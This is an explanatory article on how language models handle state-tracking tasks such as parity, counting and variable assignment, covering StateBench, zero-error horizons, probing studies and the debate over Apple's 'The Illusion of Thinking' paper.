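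## How current large language models perform

People normally use large language models without training them further, so researchers can test how well the models track a state by asking them questions. In January 2026, Sato measured zero-error horizons on several tasks, including parity. In May, Dai and Fan published *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (revised in November), which tested how far 205 models can count identical items, a task closely related to parity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced StateBench, a set of variable-assignment problems, in November.

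A few lines of Python can solve all of these problems, so a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model could run code or write out its reasoning.

| Measurement | Newest models tested | Written reasoning | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateBench | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reasoning models, setting not stated | Not stated |
| Zero-error horizon | GPT-5.2 | Off | Off |
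| Counting | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and others | Tested on and off | Off |

The commercial models tested on StateBench probably couldn't run code, because a model that wrote and ran a program to solve the problem would not have failed as these did.

The scores also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for the most demanding work, but the most recent OpenAI scores here are from earlier models.

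### Four kinds of assignment

StateBench has four levels of difficulty, which differ in what a line of the program can do:

- **Constants:** a variable gets a value once and keeps it, as in `x = 4`.
- **Overwriting:** a later line can replace the value with a new one, as in `x = 2`.
- **Increments:** a line can compute a variable's new value from its old one, as in `x = x + 5`.
- **Swaps:** a line can exchange the values of two variables, as in `x, y = y, x`.

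The task levels follow Krohn and Rhodes's decomposition of finite automata into memory units and reversible parts. Assigning constants requires only memory that can be set once, while overwriting variables requires memory that can be reset. Incrementing variables also requires counters that wrap around, and parity is the smallest case. The level that allows swapping variables includes the five-cup problem.

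All four versions of a problem come from the same source, a swap problem with 8 to 64,000 assignments and up to 16 variables. It mixes swaps, each carried out through a temporary variable, with 1 to 64 lines that set a variable to a new constant. The other versions replace lines of the source. Here is what happens to one swap if the variables start at `a = 4`, `b = 7` and `t = 1`, and increments wrap around at 10:

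| Level | Lines | Final a, b, t |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | `t = a`, `a = b`, `b = t` | 7, 4, 4 |
| Increments | `t = (t+3) % 10`, `a = (a+3) % 10`, `b = (b+7) % 10` | 7, 4, 4 |
| Overwriting | `t = 4`, `a = 7`, `b = 4` | 7, 4, 4 |
| Constants | `t = 1`, `a = 4`, `b = 7` | 4, 7, 1 |

In the constants version, every line repeats the variable's initial value, so any line that mentions a variable gives the answer. In the overwriting version, the solver has to find the last line that mentions the variable. The increments version requires adding up all the increments since the last constant, in any order. In the swaps version, the order also matters.

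This construction keeps the number of variables and the positions of the assignments the same across levels, so a model can't do better on overwriting just because those programs are shorter. The levels still differ in how many lines can affect the final result, which the benchmark measures as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change that result. The median share is 8 percent for constants and overwriting, and about 75 percent for increments and swaps. The longest chain of dependent assignments has about 21,000 steps for increments and 32,000 for swaps.

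### Networks trained on StateBench

In theory, the problems a transformer can solve at every length depend partly on the precision of its arithmetic. If each number has a fixed number of bits, a transformer can solve the constants level but nothing beyond it. With more precision inside attention, it can also solve some overwriting problems, but not all. An idealized transformer whose precision grows slowly with input length can solve every level up to and including increments, but not swaps unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose memory can also fade, can solve all four levels if its multipliers can be negative.

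*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports tests of six model designs, each with 275 million parameters. The models were trained on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested on problems with up to 64,000.

| Network | Constants, overwriting, increments | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Fail on longer problems | Not fully learned even at trained lengths |
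| Gated DeltaNet, no negative multipliers | Perfect up to 64,000 | Learned, but fails just past the trained lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative multipliers | Perfect up to 64,000 | Works up to about ten times the trained lengths |
| Hybrids of the two designs | Nearly perfect | Work on longer problems if multipliers can be negative |

Of the two transformers, the one without position encodings began to fail as soon as problems were longer than those in training. The one with rotary encodings, a common scheme based on relative distance, worked on problems up to about ten times as long as those in training.

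The transformers failed to generalize to all lengths even at the constants level. As with parity, a solution exists in theory, but training doesn't find it. The DeltaNet without negative multipliers did better than expected on increments, possibly because of rounding.

Swap problems were harder when more steps mattered, even for networks that learned the level. Training on the easier problems first made almost no difference, except that it slightly helped the transformer with rotary encodings at the lengths it was trained on.

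### Pretrained models on StateBench

The pretrained open models had no training on StateBench. The largest were two 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3 family, a transformer and a hybrid with negative multipliers. The others had 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. All the models chose among five possible final states. Each problem came in six wordings, and the reported score is for the wording on which the model did best.

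Even with this generous scoring, the models did much worse than the networks trained on the benchmark. On constants, all did well except the smallest transformer, which fell to chance on problems longer than its pretraining texts. The 7-billion-parameter models got only about 90 percent right on overwriting, and accuracy fell as problems grew longer. No model was reliable on increments, and all were at chance on swaps at every length.

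The hybrid's architecture is probably not why it failed on swaps, since smaller networks of the same kind learned swaps when trained on them directly. Ordinary text and code rarely give the full state after each step, so pretraining may have put little pressure on the model to learn how to update the state.

The four commercial models had a harder task, because they had to write the final state themselves. All of them did well on constants and overwriting. Their accuracy on increments and swaps fell as the input got longer. It reached chance, which is close to zero for a written answer, somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

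A drop to zero on swaps could come from occasional errors or from a method that stops working at some length, so these failures don't show that the models lack the right update rule. A prompt of 64,000 tokens can contain thousands of updates, and a model that gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time would complete 4,000 of them without an error less than 2 percent of the time. The same model would still usually solve the overwriting version, where only the last line for each variable matters.

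### GPT-5.2 and the string 11000

Sato's parity result is for much smaller problems. GPT-5.2 gave the right parity for every string of one to four bits, but it answered "odd" for 11000, which has two ones. Its zero-error horizon, the largest size at which it makes no mistakes, was four bits.

Sato used no tools and required deterministic output, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it writes before answering, is "none" by default. Users can set the temperature, which controls randomness, only when reasoning effort is "none". A request for deterministic output therefore runs without separate reasoning, so this failure occurred without it.

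OpenAI suggests asking the model to think or outline its steps in the reply when reasoning is off. Sato's prompts did the opposite; the multiplication prompt, for example, told the model to answer with only the integer.

In the parity test, GPT-5.2 answered immediately, much like the transformers trained only on final answers. It might still find the parity of 11000 correctly if it wrote out the running parity.

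The same model correctly multiplied all 15,876 pairs of whole numbers up to 126, whereas it got 30 strings right in the parity task. Its first error was 127 × 82, for which it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 could tell whether parentheses were balanced in strings of up to ten characters, but it accepted an unbalanced string of eleven. The parity of the length was enough to reject that string, because no string of odd length can be balanced. Sato then tried the reasoning version, GPT-5.2-Thinking, through its website in January 2026 and found that it often made the same kind of mistake. This check was informal, and the website's answers vary between attempts.

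### Counting identical items

Counting resembles parity because each item changes the state in the same way. In both tasks, no single item contains the answer, and missing one item makes the answer wrong.

Counting needs more memory as the count grows, while parity always needs one bit. Parity also requires separating ones from zeros, whereas a string of identical items can be counted from its length alone. Counting is harder when it requires a similar separation. When Dai and Fan mixed the target items with other symbols, six open models that answered immediately got only 10 to 48 percent right, even though the counts were well within the range they could handle for identical items.

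In the main test, the models received strings such as `a, a, a, a` and had to return the count as a single integer. Dai and Fan tested each length once, starting at 1, and stopped when a model was clearly failing. A model's counting capacity is the length that best separates its mostly right answers from its mostly wrong ones. Occasional errors therefore have little effect on the measured capacity, and in 284 of 296 measurements the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first error.

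Capacity is very different from a zero-error horizon. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 has a counting capacity of 113 but a zero-error horizon of 4 for parity. The gap arises partly because the tasks differ and partly because a single error ends a horizon.

Among models whose counting limit the test could determine, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Accuracy typically fell abruptly as the number of items increased, from above 80 percent to below 20 percent over a range about one tenth as large as the model's limit.

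Counting capacity has grown slowly. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window (the amount of text a model can take in) grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Some newer models did much worse than older ones from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 could count to about 620, but Claude Opus 4.7 could count only to about 157.

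The wrong answers had patterns. Some models were off by exactly 50 or 100, or kept returning the same round number. Past its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors, and this remained common when it had to write the number in words. When asked only for the last digit, it was right at 233 of 240 lengths up to 479. The last digit determines whether a number is odd or even, so a model can have the right parity and the wrong count. (All the lengths in that test were odd, however, so it wasn't a test of parity itself.)

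### Where written reasoning helps

Dai and Fan could test 77 pairs in which the same model ran with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many output tokens. Individual models went up or down:

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
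| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |

Repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 percent, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. The models could use up to 8,192 output tokens, and sixteen models reached that limit while still reasoning. Giving those sixteen four times as many tokens raised their capacity by a median of about a dozen items, but the median difference over all pairs rose only from zero to one.

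The likely problem is that the model loses its place in the input. It can write "37 so far", but nothing in a row of identical items marks where the 38th begins. In other tasks, the updates differ from one another, so the model can write down the state and find the next update by its content.

Three models did much better on such tasks. One task, a basic test of state tracking, required following a four-state machine through a list of input words. On lists of up to 320 words, GPT-5.6 Terra, with a counting capacity of 115, got the final state right 97 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5, with a capacity of 89, got it right 88 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors on running totals of up to 320 numbers.

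Dai and Fan found the same contrast when they asked models where four objects were after a series of swaps. Reasoning extended the length of series they could handle in 12 of the 13 models tested with and without it, by a median factor of 4.6. It raised the same models' counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07. Written reasoning therefore helps with the operation that models failed at on StateBench, but StateBench problems can have thousands of updates, which leaves many more chances for an error.

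A plain string of bits probably falls between these cases. Bits differ from each other, but a long string contains many similar stretches, so a model can easily lose its place. It could number the bits first if it can copy them accurately, but the two models that Dai and Fan asked to copy strings of identical items began to make errors after a few hundred.

### How much the format matters

Each StateBench problem comes in six wordings with the same underlying updates. One is simple code, and the others describe spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, colored lights, and "magic numbers" hidden among unrelated sentences. The pretrained open models did much better with magic numbers than with spreadsheet cells, despite the irrelevant text. On constants, small models were nearly perfect with magic numbers but close to chance on the same problems with spreadsheet cells.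 The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer problems with magic numbers than with spreadsheet cells.

An algorithm that only applies the updates would give the same results however the problem is worded. A language model must also recognize the updates in the text, so a large difference in its scores between wordings could come from errors in reading the problem or in tracking the state. Researchers who test only one wording can't tell how much each kind of error contributes to a low score.

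Zero-error horizons can also depend on wording. For the open model Qwen2.5-14B, Sato measured multiplication horizons of 26 to 43 across five wordings of the same question. The range for the 72-billion-parameter version was only 40 to 45.

A model's counting capacity can change when only the separator between symbols changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could count the letter "a" to 370 with commas between the letters, but only to 42 with section signs (§). Gemini 3.7 Flash was almost unaffected, at 351 and 349. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. About 77 percent of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) came from differences between models, and 6 percent from format differences that affected all models alike. The rest came from formats that suited some models better than others and from random variation between tests.

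Testing in one format is enough to roughly rank models that differ widely, but not to find a model's exact limit. Among six open models with similar capacities, format accounted for 30 percent of the variation and the choice of model for 39 percent.

### The count inside the network

When a model gives the wrong count, it may have lost the count or failed to turn it into an answer. Dai and Fan trained linear readouts on the activity at the end of the prompt to look for the count in the same six open models, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters.

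Within each model's capacity, readouts from early layers recovered the count best, and their rounded values were exactly right 69 to 96 percent of the time. Readouts from the last layer were less accurate. Beyond the capacity, the early readout still rose with the true count, but more slowly, while the last-layer readout fell. Some information about the size of the count therefore remains when the model's answers fail, but no readout gave the exact count there.

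Dai and Fan also used patching to test what the models rely on. They replaced the activity at the last eight to twelve items with activity from a string of another length, then added more items. In 10 of 13 tests, the open model gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the other string's count. Two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 tests. So the activity at those items carries a count that the models use at least some of the time.

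The same kind of replacement had a weaker effect on a swap problem in Gemma 4 26B, moving answers toward the other problem's state in 28 to 59 percent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 percent for a control replacement. The model could still correctly report the last swap in the text. With reasoning on, it reread the list of swaps and recovered the original state in 38 of 39 cases. It would not be able to recover the state this way from a row of identical items.

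*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven older open models could count the words in lists of 3 to 15 words. When the models were wrong, a readout trained on their last layer still recovered the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for readouts trained on shuffled labels. The readouts failed on counts beyond their training range, so they don't show that the models had a general counter.

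Several of these models replaced odd counts with a nearby even number, which changes the parity. Qwen2.5-32B was right every time on lists of ten common words but only 5 percent of the time on lists of eleven, where it usually answered 12. Splitting words into multiple tokens doesn't explain the errors, since every model did better on random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item.

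Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct the odd-to-even mistake by reversing and halving the output of one late part of the network. This fixed 20 to 25 percent of the errors in two Qwen models but only about 5 percent in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of mistake. In Qwen2.5-32B, it fixed 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Two models can give the same wrong answers for different reasons, even when both still represent the correct count internally.

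## What passing or failing shows about general reasoning

Failing one of these tests is not enough to show that a model does not reason, nor is a perfect score enough to show that it has learned the algorithm. GPT-5.2 got the parity of 11000 wrong, yet Sato points out that the same model can write complex code for simulating fluids.

### From failure to "the model does not reason"

Failure on long strings can be taken to show that a model never learned the parity rule, since a model that had the rule would treat the fiftieth bit just as it treats the fifth. On this argument, a model that is right on short strings and wrong on long ones must be using some other method. That method must also have produced its right answers on the short strings, so those answers are not evidence that it learned the rule.

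A model can have learned a rule and still make errors applying it, just as someone who knows how to add will probably make a mistake when adding 500 numbers by hand. A model that lacks the parity rule may also reason well about other things, so conclusions about its general reasoning need evidence from other tasks.

Most defenses of the models attribute their errors to something other than a failure to learn the rule. One such explanation is that the network has too few layers. A transformer that answers in a single pass probably can't track swaps among five objects for sequences of every length, so failing that task may only reflect the network's design. This explanation doesn't work for parity, because four layers are enough to compute it for strings of any length. It is even weaker for a string as short as 11000, since a network could process the five bits one per layer.

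Another defense is that tokenization can put several digits in a single token, so a model may never receive the bits of 11000 one at a time. This makes the task less direct but still possible, because there are only 32 five-bit strings and each reaches the model as a different sequence of tokens. Tokenization also can't be the general cause, since small transformers that receive every bit as a separate symbol still fail on long strings. Putting spaces between the bits would be a simple test of how much tokenization matters for GPT-5.2.

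A model can fail because it was told to answer at once. In Dai and Fan's tests, reasoning let most models track much longer series of swaps, so a failure without written steps is weak evidence about what the same model can do when it writes out its steps. But reasoning hardly helped models count identical items.

The most complete defense of a model that fails would be that it slipped, because a system can slip and still have the rule. Sato looked for slips in multiplication by the Qwen2.5 models. If a model follows the steps of long multiplication but makes mistakes in carrying, its wrong answers should often be off by a multiple of ten. The share of errors off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58 percent in the smallest model to 90 percent in the largest. Larger models also depended less on how often a problem appears in a large sample of web text, which suggests that they memorize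 less. GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 fits the pattern of carrying errors because it was exactly 100 too low. But the measure is imprecise, since even the smallest model, which Sato says relied mostly on memory, made this kind of error more than half the time.

This evidence doesn't carry over to parity. A parity question has only one possible wrong answer, so the answer alone can't reveal a slip. The alternative is to look at how accuracy falls with length, and that evidence is mixed. Anil and colleagues found a steady error rate on coin flips, which is consistent with slips, but Amos and colleagues found sudden collapses, which are not.

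### Should a model be allowed to run code?

A model that can run code can avoid all of these problems by writing a short program. A correct parity program expresses the rule for inputs of any length, so it is hard to argue that a model that writes one lacks the rule entirely. But the model may have copied the program from its training data, and it may still be unable to carry out the steps without running code.

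Sato excluded tools mainly to measure the model itself, but also because tools don't remove the problem. A model still has to decide when to use one, and it may answer directly when the problem looks easy, as with a short string like 11000. Code also helps only when a program can read the relevant information. If an agent loses track of what it has already tried, a program can't recover that history unless it was recorded.

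A failure shows that a particular model, with a particular prompt and settings, is unreliable at a particular problem size, which is enough for anyone who plans to use the model that way. If accuracy collapses on strings longer than those in training, the failure also shows that the model was not using the intended algorithm, even on the strings it got right. Neither result shows how the model handles unrelated problems.

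### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, set off a public argument over what such failures mean. It tested language models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves.

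The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out the full list of moves, and a simulator checked each one. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although they were mostly well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

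The Tower of Hanoi requires both choosing moves and tracking where the disks are. Each entry in the required list of moves gives a disk and two pegs, but not the positions of the other disks. Unless a model writes those positions separately, it has to work them out from all the moves so far. With eight disks, there are 6,561 possible arrangements.

Critics argued that the models had run out of output tokens. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, described puzzles that grow until models reach this limit. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, calculated that at about ten tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The limit was 64,000, so the objection is right about 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those sizes.

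But accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. In his revised comment, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one example, a model broke off its list to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early may explain some of the failures, but not wrong moves near the start of a list. With ten disks, a solution takes about 1,000 moves, and models typically made their first error within the first 100.

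Lawsen correctly pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, so models could only score zero. Shojaee and colleagues now report results only for five pairs or fewer. The remaining failures begin at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few examples of the larger puzzles in training, which would make this partly a test of familiarity.

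Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that the models could state the procedure, a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry it out.

A result in the Apple paper supports the same distinction. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before, both on the Tower of Hanoi and on a less familiar checkers puzzle. They see this as a limitation in following logical steps. Finding the algorithm was probably not the models' problem, since supplying it made little difference.

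Accuracy can collapse like this even if the model does the same thing at every puzzle size, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of making no errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved about 18 percent of eight-disk puzzles. A constant error rate of about 0.7 percent per move would produce that figure, and would lower accuracy to about 3 percent for nine disks and 0.1 percent for ten.

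Other details suggest that the error rate per move did rise with the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but with eight disks models typically made their first error at around move 40. If the error rate were constant and half the runs went wrong within 40 moves, only about 58 percent would get through 31. The rate may rise because models have to keep track of more disk positions at every move.

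Shojaee and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its output, and it still collapsed, one disk earlier than before. This rules out unlucky random token choices as the main cause, but not slips, because a deterministic model can make mistakes too.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Reasoning models available in early 2025 could not reliably write out a couple of hundred moves of a known procedure, even when given the procedure and ample space. This limitation in execution matters to anyone who relies on a model to carry out long procedures by itself, but it isn't evidence that the models' reasoning was an illusion.

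### From success to "the model has the algorithm"

Suppose a network gives the right parity for every string of up to 20 bits. It could still give any combination of answers on the roughly two million strings of 21 bits, and only one of the $2^{2{,}097{,}152}$ possible combinations is parity. However many strings researchers test, other functions will match parity on all of them and differ on untested strings.

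Most of these functions are too irregular for a network to learn, so their number is less worrying than it looks. The alternatives a network could plausibly be using include a table of counts and a separate solution for each length. Ebrahimi and colleagues think transformers learn roughly the second.

A finite set of tests can show that a machine computes parity at every length if we know how much memory it has. A standard result about finite-state machines implies that if a machine has at most $k$ states and gives the right parity for every string of up to $k$ bits, it is right at every length. For 20 states, this means testing about two million strings. But a recurrent network whose memory is a single 32-bit number can have about four billion states, so the same guarantee would require testing every string of up to about four billion bits.

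Van Rossem and Saxe avoided this problem by looking inside their network and finding that it used only a small set of states. A transformer has no fixed set of states, because the information it keeps grows with the input.

Even perfect answers at every length would not show which procedure the network uses, because several exact methods give the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence from inside the network, such as results from patching experiments.

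### Solving parity with random weights

A recurrent network can pass a long parity test without any training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed this in the 1990s in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*. They repeatedly set all the weights of a small recurrent network at random until it correctly classified 100 strings of 500 to 600 bits.

Finding a successful network by choosing random weights took an average of 2,906 attempts with one hidden unit, and 250 with ten hidden units that had no connections to themselves. The successful networks also classified all 100 strings in a separate test set correctly. The chance of guessing all 100 answers correctly is one in $2^{100}$, so the random weights must have happened to make the memory flip at each 1 in a string.

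Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, explain that solutions to problems such as parity are dense among the possible weight settings, so many random settings work. These solutions are flat minima, where the precise weights hardly matter, unlike the steep minima that Hahn and Rofin later found for parity in transformers. The difficulty of parity therefore depends on how a network processes a sequence, and a tiny network can outperform a large one on it.

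How easily guessing solves parity also depends on details of the task. When Schmidhuber and colleagues added a little noise to the bits, the one-unit network needed an average of 41,400 attempts, more than it had without noise. They recommend trying random guessing first on any new benchmark, since a problem that guessing can solve is not a convincing test of a learning method. They add that such a problem may still be a useful test for a different architecture, and researchers now use parity this way with transformers.

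A network that passes in this way may well have the parity algorithm, but that algorithm is only one bit of memory and a rule for flipping it. The network can't add two numbers or follow a program, let alone reason about an unfamiliar problem. The same is true of Van Rossem and Saxe's trained network, which answered correctly on strings of 10,000 bits.

### Does the ability carry over to other tasks?

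Performance on these tasks could still be informative about general reasoning if it correlated with performance on other tasks, but that can't be assumed even for closely related tasks. *Attend or Perish* (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on several small tasks, then tested it on longer inputs. In one task, called "value assignment", the input gives each letter a value and the model has to translate a string of letters, which requires only a lookup for each letter. The model was always right on inputs like those in training and never right on the longer ones.

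Another task had two one-bit variables, which instructions could write, read or flip. The model trained on strings of ten instructions and was right 99.2 percent of the time on strings of 11 to 100. Although changing variables could make a task harder, a long string here may require only the last few instructions, because a write instruction makes everything earlier irrelevant to that variable. The model also had to output only one bit, whereas a single wrong letter makes a whole translation wrong. Two tasks that both sound like variable assignment can give opposite results for the same model.

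Dai and Fan compared counting capacity with 66 benchmarks. One of these, the time horizon from the AI evaluation organization METR, measures how long a task a model can complete. Across 24 models, counting capacity correlated with time horizon even after they controlled for a general index of AI capability (the partial correlation was 0.74, where 1 is the maximum). The correlation with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was only 0.31 before any such control.

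This correlation remained significant after a correction for the dozens of benchmarks checked, a few of which would be expected to correlate strongly by chance. It is less clear that counting helps predict the horizon. Adding it to the general index raised the share of variation predicted, for companies left out of the fit, from 81 to 90 percent. But when Dai and Fan resampled the models, the change ranged from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 30.

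Dai and Fan state that they do not claim counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. It isn't obvious why the two should be related, because agents on long tasks can write notes, while counting identical items is hard because notes don't help. Dai and Fan suggest that an agent still has to take in its notes at each step, and that the same limited capacity may restrict how much it can take in. The correlation might also reflect differences between companies. Across 22 models, counting capacity correlated at 0.66 with the number of swaps a model could track without reasoning, but at only 0.31 when Dai and Fan excluded the five Anthropic models.

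Some ordinary code requires a reader to get almost every step right. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measures how many steps can affect the result of each function in CruxEval, a collection of Python functions whose output a model has to predict. Many of these functions score very high, like StateBench's increment and swap problems, and many others score very low.

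Code can be highly sensitive without requiring the same kind of state tracking. For example, a loop can add one letter to the end of a piece of text at each step. Changing the text at any step changes the output, so its sensitivity score is as high as possible, but nothing wraps around or changes places. The theory connects sensitivity with repeating cycles only for systems with a fixed number of states, and this text can grow without limit. CruxEval functions are also short, whereas the commercial models fell to chance on StateBench only when inputs were very long. A model could therefore do well on CruxEval and still fail on StateBench.

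The clearest evidence against equating failure with an inability to reason comes from Claude Opus 5.5. In autumn 2026, its accuracy fell to chance on long increment and swap problems in StateBench. The researchers who ran that test also worked with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to develop numerical constructions for two of their paper's proofs about which networks can track state. One of these constructions shows that rounding can let a recurrent network track parity without negative multipliers.

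The comparison holds only for Claude Opus 5.5, because the Gemini model that took the test was a different one, 3.8 Flash. It also doesn't show what Claude Opus 5.5 could have done alone, since people and another model took part. The same researchers used AI tools to help write the library that generates StateBench problems, but they don't name the tools, so that work can't be compared with any one model's score. GPT-5.2 is a clearer case, because it produced fluid simulations but gave a wrong answer for 11000.

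Such strengths and weaknesses can coexist partly because much mathematical and programming work can be checked. Anyone can test a proposed construction with a few multiplications, and if it fails, the model can try another. A model that has to report the final state of a program after thousands of updates usually gets one attempt, and a single uncorrected slip can make the answer wrong.
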